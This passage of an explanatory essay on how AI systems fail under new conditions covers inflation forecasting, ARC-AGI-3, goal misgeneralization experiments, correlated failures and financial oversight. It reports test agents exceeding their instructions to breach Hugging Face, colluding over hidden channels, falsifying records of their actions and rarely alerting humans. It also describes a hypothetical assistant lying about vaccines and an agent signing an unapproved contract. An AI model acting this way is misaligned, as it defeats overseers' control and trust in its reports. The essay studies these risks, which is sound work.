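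The same reasoning applies to search results. Ten newspapers with their own reporters should outweigh a memory more than a year old, but ten sites that copied one rumour should count about as much as one site. A system that always follows the supplied text will correct its memory quickly but also repeat hoaxes, while one that always follows its memory will avoid those hoaxes but keep outdated facts. Lazaridou and colleagues' reading test avoided most of this difficulty because the article contained the answer and the model had no reason to doubt it.

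### Forecasting inflation without the news

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and two universities asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for US consumer-price inflation in the current month and the next twelve (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026, *ChatMacro*). They repeated the question every hour from May 2024 to June 2025. For comparison, they also asked the model to pretend the date was earlier, between January 2019 and April 2024, and to ignore everything after that date. The model had no internet access, and OpenAI had announced its training cutoff as April 2023.

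The benchmark was the Cleveland Fed's published estimate of the current month's inflation. The typical errors below, in percentage points, are the square roots of the mean squared errors that Alam and colleagues report. The last two columns show how often each forecaster got the direction of change wrong.

| Period | ChatGPT, typical error | Cleveland Fed, typical error | ChatGPT, wrong direction | Cleveland Fed, wrong direction |
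|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to April 2023 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 24% | 18% |
| May 2023 to April 2024 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 67% | 8% |
| May 2024 to June 2025 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 54% | 15% |

ChatGPT's error in forecasting inflation hardly changed at its training cutoff and later fell. But inflation had become much steadier, and the Cleveland Fed's error fell far more. By the paper's measure, squared error, ChatGPT's error was 2.2 times the Fed's before the cutoff, 12.8 times in the following year and 7.3 times after that. In percentage points, the largest ratio is 3.6. Klement, in *AI can't even forecast inflation*, uses the squared-error ratios to claim that ChatGPT's forecast error was more than 12 times the Fed's and that ChatGPT is "absolutely useless for economics". After the cutoff, ChatGPT predicted the direction of inflation no better than a coin toss, though this result comes from two periods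 of only 12 and 13 months.

The model's good results before the cutoff are partly due to leakage. When asked to forecast inflation a year ahead as if it were May 2021, the model answered 8.6% in about one case in six. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, and the actual figure was 8.5%. *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici, 2023), an earlier study, found that a Google language model beat professional forecasters in most years from 2019 to 2023, but such a test can mislead because it covers years the model could have read about.

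GPT-4 Turbo's failure to forecast inflation after its training cutoff is weaker evidence of poor reasoning than it seems. Annual inflation combines twelve months of price changes, and statisticians publish most of these before the last month ends. A forecaster with the recent figures has to estimate only the latest changes, while GPT-4 Turbo had to estimate all of them. A competent economist who had gone two years without news would also have struggled.

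But such an economist would probably mention the two years. In an answer from May 2024, GPT-4 Turbo presented its numbers as based on data "up to this date" and cited the statistics bureau, the International Monetary Fund and others, none of which it could look up. Across the answers, Alam and colleagues found no significant correlation between the sources it named and its forecasts. Its forecasts for the following year also stayed nearly the same whenever they asked, which from the outside looked like a steady view of where inflation was heading.

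Alam and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4 Turbo the top ten results of a Bing search. Its forecasts then moved more from one date to the next, but they did not reliably become more accurate. The paper mentions this only briefly and gives no figures, and the model is several generations old, so newer models may make better use of the same pages. Still, forecasting inflation this way requires working out what ten web pages imply for a number that none of them contains, whereas in the Maduro case a system only needs to repeat a reliable report of the capture once it has found one.

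### Unfamiliar games

In some situations, a system can't look up the rules and can learn them only by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes small computer games designed to test this. The player gets a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a handful of actions, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers checked that random play would almost never complete a level beyond the introductory one. Each level adds to what the player has to understand.

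The designers tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two completed every level. The claim that people can solve all the games therefore means that some people solved each one, though a typical person might not solve them all.

A system's score depends on how many actions it needs. If a good human player finishes a level in $h$ actions and the system in $a$, the system gets

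$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, so taking twice as many actions earns a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score on the private test games was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That is equivalent to completing the first level of about 4 of the 55 games as efficiently as a person, and completing nothing else. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives lower scores for these later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16%, and in September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7%.

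On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9%. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that passes messages between the model and the game and determines what the model keeps from one turn to the next. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The other harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and to compress a long history instead of cutting it off. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on how much computing it could use for reasoning, and at least 96.7% with the other.

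OpenAI had already complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under official conditions, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six once it could keep its reasoning. The Decoder reports ARC Prize's reply that official scores use one standard setup to keep comparisons between companies fair. Both positions are reasonable. The 62.7% is the figure to compare with March's 0.50% or with another company's model, while the 99.9% is a better guide to what a customer could get from Astra, since a customer would use OpenAI's features. The harness still needed a capable model to reach the higher score, although The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the harness alone.

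The gap between the two scores is also a larger version of the effect Lazaridou and colleagues found with new words. Astra's weights were the same in both runs, and a model that learns something through its context loses the benefit when that context is removed.

With OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. In a separate setup that let it write programs, it built tools for each game as it played. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat, another for moving patrols, and a fourth that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The fourth program is a small drift monitor, and Astra wrote it without instructions to do so in that game.

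It is harder to say how much of the progress since March reflects a general ability to adapt. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that a developer could do well without this ability by having a model generate millions of similar puzzles, checking the solutions automatically and training on the results. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 named the correct colours for the numbers in its grids, although the researchers had not told it which number stood for which colour. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games different from the 25 public ones, but it can't inspect what companies train on. If developers have since trained on many games of this kind, part of the rise came from a smaller distribution shift rather than an improved ability to handle a large one.

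Help from people can be just as narrow. Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to build a harness around three public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on one variant of another public game, but on a different game the model scored 0.0% with or without it.

### What the games leave out

ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and goals and do not represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". Several of these differences are directly relevant to the events of 2020.

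In the games, nothing happens until the player acts, and the result appears at once. One of the longer levels takes a good player about 50 actions. A grid operator needs seven weeks to observe 50 full days of demand, and by then the worst month of lockdown was over. The player can also experiment freely, because a wrong move reduces efficiency only a little and many games have an undo key. A hospital can't try out treatments on its patients just to see what has changed, and a utility can't cause a blackout to find out how much reserve it needs.

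The games' goals are unstated but stay the same, and the screen shows when the player has completed a level. But in the Ontario hospitals, the goal changed once doctors needed to know which patients had COVID-19.

The games are harder than a crisis in one respect. Their designers removed everything that a system might know or look up, whereas in March 2020 there were newspapers, epidemiologists and reports from Italy. A system that could work out rules as well as Astra and also searched reliably for information would have had real advantages over the models of 2020. It could have read about the closures before they affected demand, then corrected its estimates as the figures came in.

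It would still have needed to notice that its old assumptions had failed, and the games hardly test that. Each run opens with the message "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," and everything on the screen is new, so the model has little reason to trust what it learned elsewhere. By contrast, Instacart's model received the same kinds of input as always, and ChatGPT received an ordinary question about politics. The games are a fair test of learning, but each level relies on the lessons of earlier ones, so the player never has to unlearn anything. A closer test would let an agent play several levels, change one rule without notice, and count the actions it wasted on the old rule.

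## Do capable systems fail differently in new conditions?

The models that failed in 2020 gave wrong outputs. Instacart's app offered products that had sold out, French forecasts of electricity demand were too high, and face-recognition software rejected genuine travellers. A system that can plan, write programs and negotiate with suppliers could fail differently. It could stay competent in new conditions but pursue a goal its designers did not intend, so that its work no longer served the people it worked for. This failure is called *goal misgeneralization*.

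In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute a goal to a system if its behaviour amounts to doing some task well, whatever happens inside it, so the word "goal" need not imply a desire. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system could have done the intended task in the new conditions, perhaps after a little tuning. A model that can no longer identify people wearing masks has lost a skill, so its failure is an ordinary failure of capability.

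The argument that capable systems are exposed to this failure has five premises:

- The situations in training fit more than one goal equally well.
- Training can therefore produce a system with an unintended goal, even if every reward was correct.
- New conditions separate the goals, so that they call for different actions.
- The system's skills survive the change.
- Neither a person nor the system's own caution stops it in time.

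The shop's two rules for toilet paper showed that several solutions can fit the training data equally well. The outcome is different for a capable system because it keeps its skill in new conditions, which looks like a safer assumption since scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 rose so fast in 2026. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) concludes that if a system that plans ahead has a biased measure of success, a better understanding of how the world works could do harm, because the system would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

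*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the dangerous kind of shift with two fractions. The intended goal and a substitute, called a *proxy*, call for different behavior in a fraction $\alpha$ of training situations and a larger fraction $\beta$ of situations in use. If a system that pursues the proxy loses 10 points of reward in each of these situations, its average loss is $10\alpha$ in training and $10\beta$ in use. With $\alpha=0.001$ and $\beta=0.9$, the average loss is 0.01 points in training, which is hardly enough to change what the system learns, and 9 points in use.

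### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration uses a video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The agent starts at the left of a level full of obstacles and enemies. Reaching a coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

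The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. Its rewards had been correct throughout training, but running right had earned as much reward as going for the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often hit it, because many coins lie on its route. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the paper suggests that the trained agent's small lead may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the score would take the trained agent for a mediocre coin collector, and would have to watch it play to find out that the coin had little effect on where it went.

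Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to narrow down what the agent had learned. The agent ran through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the part of the program that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. So the part that chose the agent's moves and the part that estimated reward had learned different proxies for the coin.

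The researchers greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Training on thousands of different levels had made the agent's skills robust, but its goal became more robust only when some levels separated the coin from the right-hand wall. Varied training data is therefore a limited remedy, because designers can vary only the features they think of. Shah and colleagues point out that many features stay fixed throughout training, and give the absence of a pandemic as an example.

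One paper describes a hypothetical assistant trained before 2020 to arrange a woman's social life. She has always met her friends in restaurants, so the assistant keeps suggesting restaurants after COVID-19 arrives, even when she asks for a video call. It then talks her out of her worries with a false claim about vaccines. An ordinary recommendation model would have made the same bad suggestion, but it couldn't have argued her into accepting it.

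### Following a bad guide

Shah and colleagues also describe a failure that nobody set up on purpose. An agent in a simulated three-dimensional world was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in a particular order and penalised for each wrong visit. During training, a second character sometimes showed the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced this guide with one that took the worst possible route. The agent skilfully avoided the obstacles as it followed the new guide and kept incurring penalties, although its input included its past rewards, which gave it the information it needed to change course.

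When the agent followed the bad guide, it scored well below zero, far worse than the 0 or 1 that doing nothing or moving at random usually scores. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent, which hurt its score less.

Both experiments are now old, and they used agents trained for simple simulated worlds. Shah and colleagues also caution that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples show that goal misgeneralization can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

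*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) applies the CoinRun design to language models. The correct answer to every training question is option A, and the trained model chooses by position instead of content. On a shuffled test with four options, a model that always chose A would score 25%. This behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization in Shah and colleagues' sense only if the model can still work out the right answer, which one could check by asking the same questions without options. The paper also reports changed behaviour on kinds of data absent from training.

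Other experiments have produced broader changes from narrow training. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a line of work in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, makes it behave badly in general. That training material is often objectionable in itself, whereas every answer in the option-A training was true. In both cases, researchers chose training data to produce the problem, so neither kind of experiment measures how common it is in the assistants people use.

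### One shortage, two failures

A hypothetical shop illustrates the practical difference. It normally sells 100 packs of toilet paper a week, but panic buying raises demand to 300 a week for six weeks, and its usual supplier can deliver at most 150.

Suppose first that the shop uses a forecaster that orders as many packs as the shop sold in recent weeks. Since the shop can't sell packs it doesn't have, recorded sales stay at 100, and so do the orders. The shelf is empty by the third day of each week. At a profit of $1 a pack, the shop loses $1,200 in profit over the six weeks. Because of the supplier's limit, a perfect forecast would have saved only $300 of that. Any customer can see the empty shelf, and a manager can fix the order in a minute.

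Now suppose the shop uses a purchasing agent with the authority to sign contracts and a target of keeping toilet paper on the shelf for 98% of opening hours. In ordinary times, the agent met the target by ordering the right amount. With only 150 packs a week, the shelf would be empty half the time. The agent finds a second supplier, who will deliver another 150 packs a week at $5 each if the shop commits for a year. No one at the shop has approved or forbidden such a contract.

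The shelf stays full, and a monitor that tracks the target shows nothing unusual. When demand falls back to 100 packs, the usual supplier can meet it alone, but the contract has 46 weeks left, and the shop owes $34,500 for 6,900 packs it doesn't need. The manager may learn of this only from the invoices and will need a lawyer to get out of the contract.

The agent's wider authority accounts for much of the difference. A crude program allowed to sign contracts could also do expensive damage, though it probably would not have found the second supplier. A spending limit would have prevented the loss, but it would also have left shelves empty whenever the manager was slow to approve a sensible purchase.

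Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on where the target came from. If the managers wrote "98% of opening hours" and forgot to add "at a reasonable cost", they specified the goal badly. If they rewarded good management of the shop as a whole and the agent learned only to fill shelves, the goal misgeneralized. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by the system's reward, which is high when it exploits a bad specification and low when its goal has misgeneralized. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can occur together.

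One of Langosco and colleagues' games has a similar reversal from scarcity to plenty. The agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every one helped the agent score. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent still made detours to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

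### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured their skill at exploiting software flaws, and the instructions limited each agent to one particular flaw in one target. OpenAI later gave access to investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

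METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked, although early accounts, such as one in Fortune (2026), described them as looking for answers to the test. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60% were primarily trying to understand the scoring, and about 30% were looking for solutions or other agents' work. These figures are rough because an AI model classified the motives, the investigators had no time to check its work closely, and the motives overlap. The agents also misjudged the scoring, spending days trying to get around a check on their methods that OpenAI had never switched on.

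In this incident, as with the shop's contract, the permitted means were not enough. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks can't be done in the permitted way, which they had not intended. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. They remained skilled, even at dividing work among hundreds of agents, but they broke the limits in their instructions.

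The July test is weaker evidence about *new* conditions. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, but OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The test may therefore have been familiar to the agents, and they may have repeated what had worked before. If training had rewarded such behaviour, faulty rewards would explain it without any distribution shift. A researcher also told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

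The incident also does not show how often ordinary products fail. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but OpenAI had turned off its filters against hacking for the test.

*Models Are Designed to Persist, Reason, and Coordinate* (2026) objects that press coverage exaggerated the models' agency and hid the people who trained and tested them. AI companies deliberately build the abilities that made the attack possible. This is a fair point about responsibility, and it fits the argument about goals. Persistence helps with hard tasks but is dangerous when a task is impossible, so a company that trains for it also has to make sure the system gives up at the right moment.

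The failure was also harder to notice than an empty shelf. When Hugging Face first reported an intrusion by an AI agent system, it did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before. OpenAI paused a number of tests when heavy use by the agents caused an outage on 4 July, but it approved a restart three days later.

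Some agents falsified records of their own actions. METR found small, fairly obvious cases in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, but human investigators depend on the same records. By contrast, the French electricity forecasts stayed on file as the model had made them, so researchers could measure every error afterwards. Hugging Face could end the intrusion by cutting off access, but could not undo the copying of private data.

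### Understanding, asking and stopping

More capable systems are better at working out what people mean, which is one reason to expect better from them. The agents in July had apparently understood what people meant. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR often found agents writing that what they were doing was unintended, and found none concluding that the attack was part of the task. Many had also recognised that the situation was abnormal, since they described their tasks as impossible, but they mostly treated this as a reason to look for another route. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

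This counts against the idea that a system that understands an instruction will follow it. Understanding could still be useful, because training can tie behaviour more closely to the intended goal. *CoinRun* reports that an agent trained with a method called ACE went back for the coin where the standard agent got stuck. The ACE agent had kept learning in the changed levels, but without any information about rewards there.

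A cautious system could also stop or ask somebody. A few agents in July showed some restraint. One called the activity malicious and declined to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but carried on with the intrusion. A third vetoed a plan to email an outside researcher for access to data, and the agent that proposed it complied. Such cases were rare. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

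METR also searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. It found between three and six, or under half a percent, and none of them went through with it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, or that there was no user to tell. Others raised their concerns with the other agents on the message board. The test ran without a user, so the figure might be much higher in an office where the agent can message its manager. But the agents that noticed they had no way to report did not look for one.

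Asking for missing information is also a learned behaviour, and it can misgeneralize like any other. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an older DeepMind language model, ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknowns, in which the computer asked for each value before answering. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded with "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues suggest a more principled approach, in which the agent keeps several candidate goals that all fit the training data and consults a person whenever those goals conflict. The shop's agent would compare "keep the shelf full" with "run the shop profitably" and ask before signing the contract. They warn that this can be too conservative if every decision has to fit every goal. For example, an agent that makes 200 decisions a day might have ten candidate goals, each of which conflicts with a different 1% of them. It would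 ask 20 questions a day, which a manager could probably handle. If a crisis meant that each goal conflicted with a different 5%, the agent would ask 100 questions a day, just when the manager was also dealing with absent staff and a queue of customers.

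## What if many AI systems fail at the same time?

During a crisis, a shop manager might just manage to answer 100 questions a day from one AI purchasing agent. If a chain of 500 shops used the same agent and sent all its questions to head office, the usual staff there would have to answer 50,000 a day. The harm a failure does depends partly on how many other systems fail with it. In a *correlated failure*, many systems fail together because they share a cause, such as the same data, model or shock.

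The pandemic caused grocery predictions at Instacart, electricity forecasts in France and sepsis alerts in Michigan to go wrong within weeks of each other, although the models were unrelated. People stepped in, and it helped that each organisation had its own engineers, so the number of people making repairs grew with the number of failures. The number of people might not grow in this way if AI did more of the work and many organisations relied on the same few models.

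### A hundred systems and ten people

Suppose a company runs 100 AI systems, each of which fails on 1% of days, and has enough staff to take over ten of them. On average, one system fails per day. If the failures are independent, the chance of exactly $k$ failures on a given day is

$$P(X=k)=\binom{100}{k}\,0.01^{k}\,0.99^{100-k}.$$

The chances for every $k$ above ten add up to about six in a billion, or one such day in more than 400,000 years, so the staff almost always cope.

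Now suppose that all the failures have a single cause, which occurs on one day in a hundred and makes every system fail. Each system still fails on 1% of days, and the average is still one failure per day. But all 100 failures now happen on the same day, and the staff can take over only ten systems, so nine tenths of all failures go unattended.

Much weaker links between the systems also cause trouble. Suppose only a tenth of each system's failures come from a shared cause, which strikes on one day in 1,000. The correlation $\rho$ between any two systems is then about 0.1. The number of failures per day has a variance of

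$$np(1-p)\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big],$$

which for $n=100$ systems is about eleven times as high as it would be if the failures were independent. But nearly all of that extra variance comes from the rare day on which everything fails. A one-year trial has a 69% chance of not including such a day, and the company would then conclude that ten people were plenty.

### Shared shocks, data and models

A shared shock can hit models that have nothing else in common, as it did in 2020. Separately built models can also have the same blind spot because they share data. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes how, if many banks relied on the same data libraries or open-source components, one undiscovered error could lead all of them to misjudge the same risks when they lend.

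A shared foundation model has a similar effect. Products from different companies may all send their requests to the same one, so they inherit its mistakes and stop working when it does. The Bank compares this to the July 2024 outage, in which a flawed update from the security company CrowdStrike caused IT failures around the world and interrupted some banking and payment services.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models on one set of multiple-choice questions and of 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%. Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture,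 agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed.

Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, because two good models that correctly answer a mislabelled question count as making the same mistake. The effect would be largest for the most accurate models. The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they fail together. But it shows that a second model is a poor check on the first. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

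Majority votes have the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so the vote missed an available right answer on about 14% of them.

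Dung and Mai (2025) apply this reasoning to AI safety, where developers often rely on several layers of protection in case one fails. If three safeguards each miss one in ten dangerous actions and fail independently, only one in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same actions, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single safeguard.

### When competing firms use one algorithm

Sharing a model can do harm even in ordinary conditions. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analysed two firms that compete to hire people and can use the same ranking algorithm. They proved that the firms' hiring decisions can be worse on average when both use the algorithm, even if it is more accurate than either firm's own judgment.

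Suppose two firms are hiring and one applicant is outstanding. The algorithm has an 85% chance of recognising her, and each firm's own staff have a 70% chance, independently of everyone else. If both firms recognise her, each is equally likely to hire her.

| How the firms choose | First firm hires her | Second firm hires her | Either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own staff | 45.5% | 45.5% | 91% |
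| First uses the algorithm, second its own staff | 55.3% | 40.3% | 95.5% |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Each firm improves its own chances by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But once both have switched, both are worse off than before, because neither notices applicants the algorithm misses.

Later work suggests that such losses are usually limited. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms do much better if they take their competitors into account instead of all interviewing the top-ranked people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the option to share a tool can do only modest harm to overall welfare if firms choose rationally whether to use it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a similar market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare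 there. These results are reassuring about the average quality of hiring, but they don't address what happens when a shared tool fails everywhere at once.

A modest average loss can still be severe for the people it affects. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The 20% may include applicants who were rightly rejected because they were unsuitable. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects can't count on the other firms' models to select them.

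### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out hundreds of traffic lights, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). The outage began at about 1:09 p.m., according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers had no power at one point, and that the outage closed shops and disrupted public transport in the busy week before Christmas.

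Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that driverless Waymo taxis had stopped in the middle of rides. Videos showed several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Three days later, Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars occasionally request confirmation before going ahead, a precaution from the early days of the service. This had worked in smaller power cuts. On 20 December the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

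A backlog of this kind can grow quickly. Waymo did not give the number of requests or of staff, but suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally get 10. If a power cut raises this to 50, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After an hour, 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach a person, so the service can break down even if every answer is correct.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. That is hard to arrange if the system handles each car without accounting for the others.

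Waymo blames the gridlock mostly on the scale of the power cut. This is plausible, since police had to direct traffic by hand and the city advised residents to stay at home, but the company has an interest in saying so. The 7,000 crossings are also hard to judge without knowing how many cars got stuck. If one attempt in a hundred had gone wrong, there would have been about 70 stalled cars, each of which could block a junction.

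As the power cut went on, Waymo suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in groups. It then began sending the whole fleet an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions with unlit traffic lights "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for police and fire crews, and to work with the mayor's office on preparedness.

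The update reduces the demand for human help, which is cheaper than keeping enough staff for the worst day of the year. But whenever a car no longer needs confirmation, a person has one fewer chance to catch a mistake. If the new rule is wrong about some kind of junction, every car will make the same mistake there. Because the cars share a model, a single update can also correct the whole fleet.

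Waymo could also stop operating, a fallback that many services lack. Its passengers could walk or wait, but a hospital or an electricity grid has to keep working while somebody repairs its software.

### What financial authorities ask for

Financial regulators worry about correlated behaviour because banks and funds can hurt one another by doing the same sensible thing at once. Suppose a fund follows its model's recommendation to sell £1 billion of bonds, and the sale lowers their price by 0.1%. If fifty funds follow the same recommendation, the price might fall by 5%. That could push other funds past their loss limits and force them to sell too.

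The Bank of England thinks AI could make this more likely if traders use the same few models or data sources, or very similar designs. It adds that models may have particular difficulty responding to unprecedented shocks. But it also says AI could help, for example by improving risk management so that fewer firms are exposed when prices fall. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, has noted that AI could let investment managers offer more customised portfolios, making their trades less alike.

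There is little evidence so far of which effect is stronger. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) surveyed authorities in 19 jurisdictions and found that few collected data on whether AI was making markets move together. The Board knew of no direct way to measure this. The report also cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which found that trading volumes and price movements were associated with ChatGPT outages. This suggests that many investors already depended on one tool, but not that it led them to make the same trades.

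The Board suggests that authorities count how many institutions use each popular model and how many critical services depend on a single provider. By April 2026 the Bank of England was testing for herding that could worsen a sell-off, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe a workshop that examined how shared technical dependencies could create common points of failure and proposed a classification of how firms could respond.

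Authorities mostly ask individual firms to arrange their own fallbacks. The Bank expects firms to be able to keep vital services running, and warns of wider risks if they can't move quickly to another provider. Britain also has rules for *critical third parties*, suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Bank says that some AI providers could come under these rules. But Insurance Journal reports that a parliamentary committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to include major AI and cloud companies before the end of 2026.

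In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board published a report proposing 12 practices for financial institutions, including performance management and human oversight, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). The Asian Banker notes that the Board also warns in the report that shared models could amplify herding in a downturn. In its headline, The Asian Banker says the Board is pointing banks "towards AI monitoring AI" as human oversight reaches its limits.

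These fallbacks protect a firm best when it is the only one in trouble. A bank can switch to a second provider with spare computing power, but perhaps not if fifty other banks are switching to it on the same morning. An AI monitor can handle far more work than a person, but it will approve the mistakes of the system it monitors if both have the same blind spots. Regulators could test for both problems by having many firms rehearse the loss of the same model on the same day.

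### Keeping people able to take over

There were too few people to keep up with requests in San Francisco, or at least they answered too slowly, but they didn't obviously lack skill. Having enough people helps only if they can still do the work. In a 2024 survey cited by the Bank of England, about half of the financial firms that responded said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used. This doesn't show that their staff had lost the ability to lend or trade without AI, since a firm can use a system well without knowing how it works. But it suggests that many firms would need outside help to find a fault, and if their systems failed together, they would all need it at once.

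Correlated failures also give people less practice at taking over. In the example of 100 systems and ten people, independent failures give each person about 36 chances to take over in a year. If all the systems fail together on one day in a hundred, each person takes over on fewer than four days a year, always in a crisis. People would have to practice in drills, as airline pilots rehearse engine failures in a simulator because they rarely experience one in flight.

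People could lose knowledge of the work as well as practice at it. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano points out that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand its field quite well. He expects that AI may take over deployment too. A company might then have no one who had ever known how to do the work without AI, and hiring more supervisors would not help.

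### A failure beyond recovery

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano argues that society may hand so much work to AI that "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure". In his scenario, a local shock makes a few systems fail. Their failures change the conditions in which other systems operate, so that those conditions no longer match the other systems' training and they begin to fail too.

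Whether such a chain dies out depends on how many further failures each failure causes. Call the average $R$. If $R$ is below 1, then ten initial failures lead to a total of

$$\frac{10}{1-R},$$

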